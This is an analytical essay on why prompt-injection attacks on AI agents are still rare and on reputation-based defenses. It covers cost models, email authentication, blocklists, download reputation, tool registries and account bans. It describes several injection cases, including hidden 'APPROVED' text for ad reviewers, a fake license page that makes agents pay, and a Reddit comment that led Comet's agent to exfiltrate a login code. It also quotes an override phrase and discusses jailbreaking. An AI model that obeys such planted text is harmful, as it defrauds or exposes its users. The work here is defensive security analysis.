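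Injections this rare are hard to screen for. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, more than 99 percent of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be false. Some pages also include instructions for AI agents for good reasons. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with an instruction to agents not to obey the malicious examples it quotes.

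A newer survey found even fewer attacks, though it looked only at HTTP headers, the technical notes that a web server sends with a page. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million responses from web servers and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 with injection attempts. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also read the files in which 113,457 sites leave guidance for language models, and found two injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had found thousands of injections in headers, but they counted every page, and one server setting can put the same header on all of a site's pages. They also treated every suspicious phrase in a header as an injection, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that attacks have declined.

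All of these surveys probably undercount the more dangerous attacks. Searching for stock phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" misses notes that read like ordinary office business, which evaded detectors in the adaptive tests. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attacker would try to reach a company's assistant.

### Attempts to make money

A few attackers clearly want money. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with an invented discount and fake customer comments. The page also contained hidden text, meant for any AI system reviewing the advertisement, which falsely said that a compliance team had already checked it and repeated the word "APPROVED". The scammer wanted to get past an automated reviewer and then cheat human customers in the usual way. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling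 a deployed ad-checking system.

Another scam tries to take money from the agent directly. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a website posing as software documentation. In hidden text, the scammers tell coding agents that they can fix an error by buying a $3 license, by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it on 26 language models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money and set no spending limit, so it measured what an agent might do with few restrictions.

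Zscaler found no clear sign that a real agent had paid. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the license fee and may have come from earlier scams. The page also shows its payment options to human visitors, so the scammer can earn money even if no agent falls for it.

Criminals have also started selling tools for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes software sold on closed forums that puts injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The calendar tool is the most worrying because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant may then read it while summarizing the day. Other products look less finished, including one that places its instruction in a part of a PDF that an agent may never read. Sophos, another security company, has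 seen more criminals advertising for AI prompt engineers since January 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint researchers found the same injection templates on several domains and suspect organized tooling, although they saw no sophisticated coordinated campaign.

### The price of a working injection

The adaptive tests give a rough idea of what an attacker has to spend, since a typical success took between a dozen and 500 attempts. Suppose each attempt costs ten cents in model use, and the attacker spends a day of work valued at $200 and pays $150 for a month of one of the new tools. Even with 500 attempts, the total is $400, half of which is the attacker's own time.

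Better models raise this price less than the low success rates of attacks on them suggest. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2 percent of Gray Swan's tests when attackers had 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 740 attempts on average, at a cost of $74. This assumption favors the attacker, since attacks may succeed quickly on some tasks and never on others. Even so, model use would be a small expense unless attackers needed tens of thousands of attempts.

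Delivery is also cheap. An email costs almost nothing to send, and a web page costs a few dollars a month. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the assistant of a bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes an injection in the transfer's description field. When the victim asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and shows the victim a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and carried out the attack as a test, not in response to a crime. Two cents per message is roughly 250 times what spammers paid in 2008, but it is still trivial if even a few victims hand over access to their accounts. However, the bank can see which account sent the transfer, while an email or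 a web page can be anonymous.

### What the attacker could earn

The license scam would need 134 payments of $3 to recover $400. If visiting agents ran on Zscaler's 26 models in equal numbers, four in 26 would pay, so the scam would need visits from about 870 agents that can spend money without asking anyone. There were probably few such agents in mid-2026, and a scammer can't increase their number by writing a better injection.

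Larger targets look much more attractive. The average loss from business email fraud reported to the FBI was about $129,000. If an injection could get a company's agent to pay a false invoice of that size, an attacker who spent $400 on each company would break even if one attack in about 320 succeeded.

A criminal will still prefer another crime if it pays better. Let *r* be the chance of success, *g* the gain and *c* the cost of each attack. Injection is the better choice only if

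*r*(agent) × *g*(agent) − *c*(agent) > *r*(person) × *g*(person) − *c*(person)

Suppose that writing to a company's accountant takes a day, costs $200 and works once in a hundred times. The attacker steals an average of $1,290 per attempt, for an expected profit of $1,090. An injection that costs $400 and could steal the same amount would have to work on about 1.2 percent of companies to be as profitable. If only one company in 20 has an agent that can make payments, and the attacker can't tell which ones do, the injection would have to work on 23 percent of those that do. Reusing it against 100 companies cuts the cost to $4 each but only lowers the required success rate to 17 percent. In this example, the share of companies with agents that can make payments matters far more than the cost of the injection.

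People are also still easy to deceive. In the phishing experiment described earlier, AI-written emails had a 54 percent click-through rate. A click doesn't always lead to a loss, but few prompt injections succeed that often against a good model. Proofpoint speculates that criminals still target people rather than AI systems because it works so well.

Criminals can also use AI agents to carry out attacks. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports on thefts that the security company Gambit traced to attackers using Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models. If the records sold for only a dollar each, they would pay for 24,000 scans. A criminal who is good at using AI can therefore make money without tricking anyone else's agent.

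### Chokepoints for different attackers

Card payments were a chokepoint for spam because sellers needed a bank for every sale and couldn't quickly replace one. Attackers of agents want different things, and many don't depend on any service in this way. The table lists what each attacker still needs after the injection has worked.

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker still needs | How hard it is to replace |
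|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to pay | A merchant account or a cryptocurrency wallet | Some delay for an account, none for a wallet |
| Steal data or passwords | A server or mailbox to receive them | A few dollars |
| Spy for a government | A server or mailbox to receive the data | A few dollars, with no need for a profit |
| Influence AI search results | A page that the search system trusts | Possibly months to build up a new site |
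| Destroy files or disrupt work | Nothing | – |

Payment intervention could hurt the license scam, since Stripe can close the scammer's account once someone reports it. But the scammer appears to sell cheap software, which card companies probably watch less closely than online pharmacies, so opening another account may be easier. Cryptocurrency is also a better alternative for this scammer than it was for sellers of counterfeit software, because an agent with a funded wallet can pay with it as easily as by card, and no bank can close the scammer's wallet.

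The companies that give agents the ability to pay may be a better chokepoint than the ones that receive the money. So far, few agents can pay for anything on their own. If a handful of companies end up providing that ability and the market stays concentrated, each could block a known scam for all its customers and require approval for payments to new recipients. They would also see payments leave even if the money went to a wallet. But anyone who gives an agent direct control of a wallet avoids these checks.

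Data theft has no equally good chokepoint on the attacker's side. A thief can replace a blocked domain as cheaply as a spammer can, and needs a server only long enough to receive one message. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude needed only a website that recorded which pages the agent requested. Defenders can accomplish more by controlling where the agent may send data than by shutting down the servers that receive it. Thieves do still have to turn stolen passwords and card numbers into money, and banks already interfere with that step.

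Search engines may also be a useful chokepoint. Both campaigns that Zscaler found, the license scam and a fake version of the cryptocurrency service DeBank, used tricks to rank highly in search results so that agents would find them. Many attackers depend on search rankings, which only a few companies control, and a site that loses its ranking takes longer to replace than a domain name. But attackers can avoid search engines by sending injections in emails, documents or calendar invitations.

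The military glasses scam is still vulnerable to the old methods. Its "Buy Now" button sends human customers to an online store, so the seller needs a way to take their money. Injection changes how the advertisement gets published, but the rest works like ordinary fraud.

Economic pressure can't deter a vandal who wants an agent to delete files, because the vandal earns nothing from the attack. It can do little to deter a spy whose government pays regardless of profit. Defenders have to prevent these attacks or limit the damage.

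### Jailbreaks and open-weight models

A person who jailbreaks a model to learn something dangerous sells nothing either. The developer can make the answer harder to get by banning accounts, or by training the model so that a jailbreak takes weeks instead of minutes. Banks can disrupt the income of criminals who jailbreak a model for help with fraud or hacking, but that income comes from their later crimes and depends only partly on the model.

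Open-weight models limit how much a developer can raise the price. An attacker who finds a jailbreak too expensive can download another model, which no company can monitor or withdraw. The most that a rational attacker would spend on jailbreaking a closed model is therefore

maximum spending = value of the closed model's help − value of the best open-weight model's help

If both models do a task well, such as writing a phishing email, the difference is close to zero. In that case, making the closed model harder to jailbreak protects its developer's reputation but hardly reduces phishing. The difference may be large for a task that only the closed model can do, and its safeguards then matter a great deal.

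Each new open-weight model can narrow the gap with closed models, so safeguards on a closed model mainly delay an attacker until an open-weight model can do the same task. The delay may be longer for some dangerous tasks than for others. The attackers in the credit card thefts already combined Claude with DeepSeek and GLM models. Many models in those two families are open-weight. Blocking the attackers' access to Claude might have slowed them, but probably wouldn't have stopped them.

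How much this delay helps depends on the kind of harm. If a company uses the time to find and repair flaws in its software, attackers using the next open-weight model will have fewer flaws to exploit. Instructions for making a weapon remain useful even after such repairs, so for them the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare other protections, such as controls on materials.

Injection is different because the attacker needs the victim's agent, which has access to the victim's mail or money. A downloaded model lacks that access, so it can't replace the agent. Open-weight models still make injection easier by giving attackers something to practice on, but hardening an agent protects its users even if an equally capable open-weight model exists.

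### Bug bounties as a rival buyer

Someone who discovers a new attack can report it for a reward instead of using it or selling it to criminals. Under a bug bounty program, such as the one Google runs for its AI products, a company pays outsiders to report flaws so that it can fix them. Contests like the one Nasr and colleagues held serve a similar purpose, and $20,000 in prizes was enough to attract hundreds of people.

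A bounty can compete with the criminal market without matching its highest prices, because the money is legal and certain. The price it has to beat is roughly

value to a criminal = companies reached before a fix × chance of success × gain from each

An injection with a 1 percent chance of stealing $129,000 from a company is worth about $1,290 to a criminal if used against one company and $129,000 if used against 100. Bounties therefore have to be highest for attacks that work on a widely used product. Fixing the flaw quickly also helps, because the criminal can then reach fewer companies.

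Buying up attacks works best when they are scarce. Paul's maze of links depended on one exception in Claude's rules for opening web addresses, and Anthropic could close it for every user. But when an injection relies only on persuasive wording, another attacker can find a new wording in a few hundred attempts. A company couldn't afford to buy every wording, so it should pay much more for a new strategy than for a variation on an old one. The PIPETTE experiments support this, since a larger collection of similar attacks didn't reliably produce a more robust agent.

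Bounties for jailbreaks may win over hobbyists who enjoy breaking models and would otherwise publish their methods, but they offer nothing to someone who wants the forbidden answer itself. That person can keep using a jailbreak privately while others report theirs. The contests also don't show that bounties draw people away from crime, since most participants probably never considered it.

### Why serious attacks are still rare

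One possible explanation is that defenses are already strong. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that injection came first in the August ranking by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks. The ranking relies mainly on a vote by practitioners, and injection would not have made the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's reason is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". According to the security firm Citadelo, the ranking drew on 7,714 incidents, all from public vulnerability databases, which would miss a theft that the victim never traced to an injection.

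The web surveys fit this explanation poorly. They count attempts whether or not they succeed, so a good defense can lower the count only by discouraging attackers from trying. If criminals were trying hard and failing, the surveys should have found more careful attempts at theft than they did. Researchers who try to break agents often succeed. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

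Defenses do stop some attacks. Most of Zscaler's 26 models refused to pay for the fake license, and the common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' survey rarely worked. Someone who copies an old injection from the internet will probably earn nothing and may give up. Defenses therefore explain why unskilled attackers have had little success better than they explain why skilled attackers are absent.

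The other explanation is that agents are not yet worth the effort. Google writes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems they compromised in the past often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. This fits the calculation above, in which a criminal does better by deceiving an accountant as long as few companies have agents that can pay. It also fits what skilled criminals do instead. They use agents to steal card records, and they publish malicious add-ons for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of these add-ons in the first half of 2026. A user who installs one may give the attacker control directly, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a model with a hidden instruction.

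Poor returns therefore explain why serious thefts are rare better than strong defenses do, although attacks by private email may be more common than anyone has measured. The low losses so far are little evidence of how well defenses will work once many agents can pay bills and read confidential mail. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, and the tools on sale since mid-2026 suggest that some criminals expect the same. If skilled attempts multiply while losses per agent stay low, that will be much better evidence that the defenses work.

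## Reputation of senders, files, websites and accounts

A filter that reads only a message's wording has little evidence of an attack when the message looks like ordinary office mail. Filters can also check who sent the message and how that sender has behaved before. A reputation is a score for an identity, such as a domain, file or account, computed from its past behavior. Attackers can reword a message in seconds but need much longer to build a good record, so reputation works best where identities are hard to fake and hard to replace.

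### How a domain earns delivery

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, so a mail provider first has to establish which domain a message came from. Three checks do this, using records that each domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. For SPF, the owner lists the servers that may send the domain's mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on that list. For DKIM, the sender's server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key from the domain's records. Either check can pass for a domain other than the one in the "From" line, so DMARC requires at least one of them to pass for the "From" domain. DMARC also lets the owner tell receivers whether to quarantine mail that fails, reject it or do nothing special.

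Authentication identifies the sender, as eWeek pointed out, but doesn't show whether the mail is worth reading. According to Boston Linux & Unix's *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), a mailing-list summary of a Google paper, Gmail could authenticate about 74 percent of its legitimate mail and 40 percent of its spam. Passing authentication therefore multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by only 1.85. In the earlier scoring example, the word "delivery" multiplied the odds that a message was spam by slightly more than that.

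The Google paper, Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006), describes how Gmail scored each authenticated domain from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam). The score depends on how the filter classified the domain's past messages and how users corrected it. In simplified form,

reputation = 100 × (*a* − *s* + *u*) / *n*

*n* is the number of messages from the domain, *a* is how many the filter accepted, *s* is how many accepted messages users reported as spam, and *u* is how many messages users rescued from the spam folder. The table applies the formula to three invented domains that each sent 10,000 messages, using Boston Linux & Unix's example thresholds of 5 and 80.

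| Domain | Accepted by filter | Reported as spam | Rescued | Reputation | Decision for the next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 9,500 | 100 | 200 | 96 | Inbox |
| Pushy retailer | 7,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 58 | A statistical filter reads it |
| Pill seller | 600 | 400 | 0 | 2 | Spam folder |

Unlike the retailer, most domains scored below 5 or above 80, so Gmail could decide on much of its authenticated mail without analyzing its content. eBay scored 98.2, high enough to skip the filter. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007) quotes Taylor's explanation that many messages in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with poor sending habits. The split was even sharper in a similar system that Singaraju built for a doctoral dissertation and tried at one organization, where 97.8 percent of sender identities scored at one extreme or the other.

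Taylor was confident that domains near zero were spammers, because users who disagreed would have taken the messages out of the spam folder. But Google's engineers later admitted that hardly anyone looks there. Under the formula, a domain whose mail all goes to spam has a reputation below 5 until recipients move one message in 20 out of the folder. A legitimate business that lost its good reputation after a break-in could therefore have trouble getting it back.

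### How fast blocklists caught Storm

Smaller mail servers receive too little mail to score senders on their own, so many use blocklists, which are shared lists of machines that have recently sent spam. Kanich and colleagues monitored one of them, the Composite Blocking List, during the Storm campaigns of spring 2008, when it contained four to six million addresses that had sent mail to spam traps.

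Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point. Of these, 77 percent were on it before the researchers saw them receive any spamming orders, typically 4.4 days before. Half of the rest appeared within 1.5 hours. Of the computers that never appeared, more than three quarters never reported delivering a message. So fewer than 5 percent of all the computers delivered spam and stayed off the list.

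The list worked quickly, but many recipients got no benefit from it. Some mail servers accepted as much spam from a computer after it was listed as before, and a large group of small domains seemed to have no effective protection. The list was also unstable. A typical address dropped off the list and came back five times, mostly because of what looked like maintenance errors.

Storm could also replace the computers it lost, since it was infecting thousands of new ones a day. Kanich and colleagues write that blocklists had driven spammers to build large botnets, because a hijacked computer starts with a clean record.

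### What the 2024 sender rules changed

Reputation is useful only if senders authenticate their mail, and for years many didn't. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that Gmail would require authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo introduced similar rules. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. A domain that reaches the 5,000-message threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now temporarily or permanently rejects some mail that breaks the rules.

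Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50 percent more bulk senders followed good security practices. If the two figures for unauthenticated mail describe the same decline, about 143 billion such messages remained, or about 57 for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

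These numbers measure authentication, not spam. A spammer who registers a domain and sets up its records correctly still counts toward Google's success. As evidence about harm, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* cites a 35 percent drop in scams reported by users in the first month of the 2024 holiday season, compared with a year earlier. Google credits the security features it launched that year as a group, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown.

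Many domain owners also did only what the rules required. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain owner asks receivers to take no action against forged mail. The surveys below count domains, so they don't show how much email each policy covers.

| Survey | Domains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) | Top million, May 2023 list | 60.2% publish an SPF record |
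| EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) | Top 1.8 million, early 2026 | 52.1% have a valid DMARC record, but only 22.9% ask receivers to quarantine or reject failing mail |
| Berezin | Those of the top million with a DMARC record | 46.9% enforce it fully |

Berezin found that the most common DMARC record, which 58,064 domains use verbatim, contains only the version number and the policy "none". The share of domains that enforce a policy had fallen slightly over the previous month. EasyDMARC and Valimail sell help with DMARC, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but their conclusion matches his.

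A policy of "none" still has some use. The domain's real mail passes the checks and builds a reputation, and a receiver can count a failed check against a forged message even if the owner hasn't asked it to. But the owner gives up the simplest way to stop other people from sending mail in the domain's name.

### Files that nobody has seen before

An attacker can make a new malware file for every victim, so a list of bad files is always out of date, and no list of good files can include every legitimate program. *CAMP* (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Google built into Chrome to judge files on neither list without examining their contents.

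When a user downloads a program, Chrome first checks two lists stored on the user's computer, one of known malware sites and one of trusted domains and software publishers. Local checks settle about 70 percent of downloads. For the rest, Chrome sends Google a description of the file that includes the download address, the server's IP address, the links that led there, and the file's size, signature and hash (a fingerprint calculated from its contents).

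For each of these features, the server counts total downloads and malicious downloads, so the record for an IP address might be 6 malicious out of 10. A rule might trigger a warning when a site has enough downloads on record and the malicious share is above a threshold. Google labels files by running them in virtual machines and watching what they do, so it doesn't depend on users to report malware.

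CAMP also has a verdict of "unknown", which a file gets if Google has never analyzed it, no trusted publisher signed it, and neither the file nor its site is popular. Chrome then warns the user that people don't commonly download the file and offers to delete it.

From February to July 2012, CAMP served about 200 million people and handled eight to ten million requests a day. Its false positive rate was around 1 percent, with three peaks near 2 percent. A 2 percent rate falls to 0.6 percent if the downloads that Chrome approved by itself are included. In June, CAMP missed about 30 percent of malware because Google had set the thresholds to avoid false alarms.

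Even so, many warnings were probably wrong. CAMP labeled 200,000 to 300,000 requests a day as malicious. If it labeled 250,000 out of nine million, the error rates above imply that about 88,000 of those warnings, or roughly a third, were for harmless files. The true share may be lower, because Google's virtual machines missed some malware and the researchers counted CAMP's correct warnings about it as false.

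Of about 8,400 files CAMP flagged, the best of four antivirus products detected only 25 percent, and all four together detected less than 40 percent. The researchers ran these products without internet access, so the products couldn't use their makers' reputation data. One campaign in early 2012 spread fake antivirus software through more than 13,000 domains in about two weeks. Half of the domains lasted less than seven minutes, and the attackers changed the file about every ten minutes, too fast for any blocklist to keep up. CAMP warned users from the start because the files were unknown, and attackers can't easily avoid that verdict by changing files or domains quickly.

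Microsoft's SmartScreen uses fewer inputs. According to Abu Rajab and colleagues, it scores the download address, the file and, if the file is signed, its publisher. A new version of a signed program can therefore benefit from its publisher's reputation, while an unsigned program from a new developer starts with none. Microsoft said in 2011 that about 90 percent of downloads had an established reputation and caused no warning, and that an unknown program had a 25 to 70 percent chance of being malware. By those figures, 30 to 75 percent of the warnings about unknown programs were false alarms. The figures don't measure how much malware got past SmartScreen.

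### Fresh, hijacked and purchased identities

Defenders anticipated the obvious ways spammers could respond to these measures. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, an early guide to SPF, Wong included a section of mock advice to spammers: authenticate your mail, buy your own domains, reuse expired ones, and try to buy accreditation and fool the reputation services.

A fresh identity is the cheapest of these options. In Singaraju's data, senders with low scores lasted 17 days on average and those with high scores 62, and many senders appeared on only one day. A spammer profits from a new domain only if its emails earn more than its price before its score drops. Storm's pharmacy emails would have earned a hired spammer about $3.93 per million, so the spammer would have had to send about 254,000 of them to recover the price of a $1 domain. A system that recognizes the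 domain after 20,000 emails makes this spam unprofitable, unless a clean domain gets far more mail delivered than Storm's computers did. The same system wouldn't stop a fraudster who hopes to steal $129,000 with a single email.

Defenders can treat every newcomer with suspicion, as CAMP does, but this also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when anyone can get a new name for free, and that charging for names is one way to reduce that distrust.

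Spammers can exploit someone else's good reputation by breaking into a business's mailbox or sending through a respected service. Taylor and colleagues saw them create thousands of accounts at free email providers. To pass the picture puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, the spammers had other people solve them, either for pay or because they thought they were unlocking another website. Receivers can't block all of Gmail to stop a few thousand accounts. The provider can close those accounts, but it finds outgoing mail harder to score than incoming mail because it often doesn't learn whether recipients marked a message as spam.

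Attackers can also buy a history or slowly earn one. *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation*, by the domain registrar Namefi, describes a trade in old domains and in "warm-up" networks that help a new sender look established. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years as a helpful contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, before adding a backdoor. Because Jia Tan's past behavior had been good, a score based on it would not have raised an alarm. An engineer noticed the backdoor in 2024 only because logins had become slightly slow.

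### Trusted websites with hostile comments

The website an AI agent reads is the closest equivalent to an email sender's domain. Site reputation should help against attackers who run their own sites, such as the one behind the fake license page that Zscaler found. Site owners had planted most of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' survey. An agent could refuse to buy anything on the instructions of a site that hardly anyone visits.

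A site's reputation doesn't protect an agent from malicious instructions if strangers can post there. In August 2025, the browser maker Brave demonstrated this on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, in an attack that involved only sites with excellent reputations. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account, copied the email address and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

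A score for the whole site can't catch such an attack. If one comment in a million is hostile, the site scores 99.9999 on Taylor's scale. Each commenter would need a separate score. CAMP does this for services that give out free web addresses, scoring each customer's address separately because the owners differ. Reddit records each account's age and how other users have rated its comments, and it could pass that information to agents in a form that the commenter can't alter. But an attacker could buy an old account. Many pages, such as product listings with reviews from several sources, also don't identify their authors.

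Treating unknown sites as suspicious also interferes more with agents' work than with downloading files. Most downloads come from relatively few sources. Abu Rajab and colleagues estimated that a list of 1,000 trusted domains would cover 73 percent of the downloads that Chrome had to judge, and a list of 1,000 trusted publishers about 85 percent. But people often use agents to find things on sites they don't know, such as a small hotel's website, which may have few visitors and still be the right place to book a room.

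A reputation system for web pages would need labels, and few could come from users because they rarely notice injections. Developers could copy CAMP's solution by sending a test agent to a page and checking whether the agent does anything its task doesn't require. An attacker could then show the test agent a harmless page, or write an injection that works only on agents with access to a mailbox. CAMP had a similar problem with addresses that worked only once, but it could fall back on a verdict of "unknown" because warnings about unfamiliar programs are often right. Nearly all unfamiliar web pages are harmless, so the same fallback would mostly produce false alarms.

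### Who wrote it and who may give orders

Even if every paragraph an agent read carried an unforgeable signature, the agent would still have to decide which ones to obey. Suppose a company's IT department emails all staff, asking them to delete old files from a shared folder by Friday. The email is authentic and the department is honest. An agent asked to summarize an employee's inbox should report the request and leave the files alone, because its user hasn't asked it to delete anything.

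An agent has to decide whether a message is believable and whether its author may direct the agent's actions. A spam filter can leave both decisions to the person who reads the message. A sender's reputation is relevant to the first decision. The second depends on what the user has asked for, so a sender with a perfect reputation score has no more authority than a stranger.

If a user tells an agent to do whatever Anna asks in her next email, the agent needs to know that the email is really from Anna. DMARC helps by showing that it came from her company's domain. But it doesn't show that Anna wrote the text, since a thief may be using her mailbox, or Anna may have pasted in a passage from a website without noticing the instructions in it. Even an authentic email should therefore authorize only the kind of action the user had in mind.

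Current models can't reliably enforce such a rule, because they process the user's request and everyone else's text in one stream. A label such as "from a trusted sender" might even make an injection more persuasive. Reputation is more useful in the program around the model, where a permission system can, for example, stop the agent from sending email after it reads something from an unknown source.

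### Registries of tools and plug-ins

Reputation carries over better to the tools that people install in their agents. A tool resembles a downloaded program in that it has one publisher, a hash identifies each version, and a registry can test it in a virtual machine and remove it for everyone. CAMP's three questions about an unknown file would all apply to a tool: whether anyone has analyzed it, whether a trusted publisher signed it, and whether many people use it.

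Early registries required much less. ClawHub, which distributes add-ons for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, at first accepted them from anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker could get one with little more than a week's wait. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it had examined on ClawHub, or 12 percent, were malicious.

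Popularity was no better as a guide. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless add-on with a simulated backdoor to the same registry and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded add-on. Developers in several countries installed it. To guard against this sort of cheating, CAMP's server discards requests that don't seem to come from ordinary users before it counts anything.

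A tool's good record can also mislead users, because an update can change what the tool does. In September 2025, Koi described postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as promised, but the next one added a line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer. Users can protect themselves by pinning the version they install and reviewing each update, since a changed hash shows that the file has changed. This doesn't work for tools that run on the publisher's server, because the publisher can change them without sending users a new file.

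Unlike ordinary programs, tools can also be attacked through their descriptions, because the model reads a tool's description to learn what the tool does and an attacker can put an injection there. A registry therefore has to check the text as well as the code, but its only detectors for the text are imperfect ones that adaptive attackers already beat.

### Agents that sign their requests

Websites can't easily tell a customer's shopping agent from a scraper. Cloudflare and other companies have developed a method called Web Bot Auth that works much like DKIM. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each web request with the matching secret key, and the website verifies the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A site can then record how each operator's agents behave, and limit or block those that misbehave.

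Signing requests this way mostly protects websites. It also helps an agent's user indirectly, because criminals can no longer pass off their own programs as ChatGPT's agent at a shop or bank that checks signatures. But the signature only identifies the operator and doesn't show why the agent is making the request. If a prompt injection causes a genuine agent to buy the wrong thing, the agent still signs the order correctly, much as a hijacked mailbox sends mail that passes DMARC.

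The site could also score each user of an operator's agents instead of the operator as a whole. That would tie the reputation more closely to the person responsible, but it would also let every website track that person's agent, so privacy is a good reason for caution.

### Banning the accounts of jailbreakers

Banning accounts is a natural way to act against jailbreakers, but it works poorly against injections because the attacker usually has no account with the developer. If an injection makes an agent steal data, the account in the developer's records is the victim's.

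Developers' misuse reports show that they ban many accounts and that the bans often come late. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransom. Anthropic banned the accounts after discovering the operation and built a classifier to look for others like it. In November it reported on a Chinese state-sponsored group that had directed the same agent at about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The group had told the model that its members worked for a legitimate security firm and had split the attack into innocent-looking steps. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them.

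OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Such totals measure the defenders' activity, but nobody knows how many networks the defenders missed. Refusing a request also may not stop an operation. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later returned for help editing reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

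Attackers can also prepare for bans by spreading their work over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. In one case, a reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from ordinary customers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so losing any one of them hardly mattered. These companies mostly didn't need jailbreaks because they wanted Claude's ordinary answers, but a jailbreaker could use the same resellers.

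Bans work better against long operations than against single questions. Someone who wants one forbidden answer gets it before the ban. A group that is using an agent to explore a victim's network over several weeks loses its working setup and has to start again, perhaps after the developer has warned the victim.

Developers can't ban every account that a detector flags. Serious attackers are probably such a small share of customers that most flagged accounts will belong to honest people, just as most of the injection detector's alarms were false in the earlier example. Developers can instead watch flagged accounts more closely or have people review the worst cases.

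### Verified access to stronger models

If new accounts are easy to create, a developer can limit its most useful models to verified accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new account, because they need another person's ID.

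Verification can also help distinguish honest requests from malicious ones when they look the same. For example, a security professional and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals and companies fuller help with such work. Anthropic could set up a similar arrangement with Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards.

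An example with invented numbers shows the advantage. Out of 10,000 requests for help with exploiting software, 9,900 come from professionals and 100 from attackers. 80% of the professionals verify themselves, but only 5% of the attackers manage to.

| Account | Requests from professionals | Requests from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7,920 | 5 |
| Unverified | 1,980 | 95 |

A developer that refuses these requests from unverified accounts stops 95 of the attackers' 100 requests and turns away 1,980 legitimate ones. Without verification, it could stop attackers only by refusing everyone, including all 9,900 professionals. The result depends on how many attackers get verified. If half of them did, the same policy would stop only 50 of their requests and still turn away 1,980 legitimate ones.

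Attackers can try the three standard evasions here as well. They can use a forged or rented identity document, steal a professional's account, or set up a small security firm and behave well for a year. Each takes more effort than opening a new email account, but an intelligence service can do all three. Verified users also get more dangerous help, so a stolen verified account can do more damage than a stolen ordinary one. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring users after verifying them. Verification may also shut out honest researchers who have no employer or accepted identity document.

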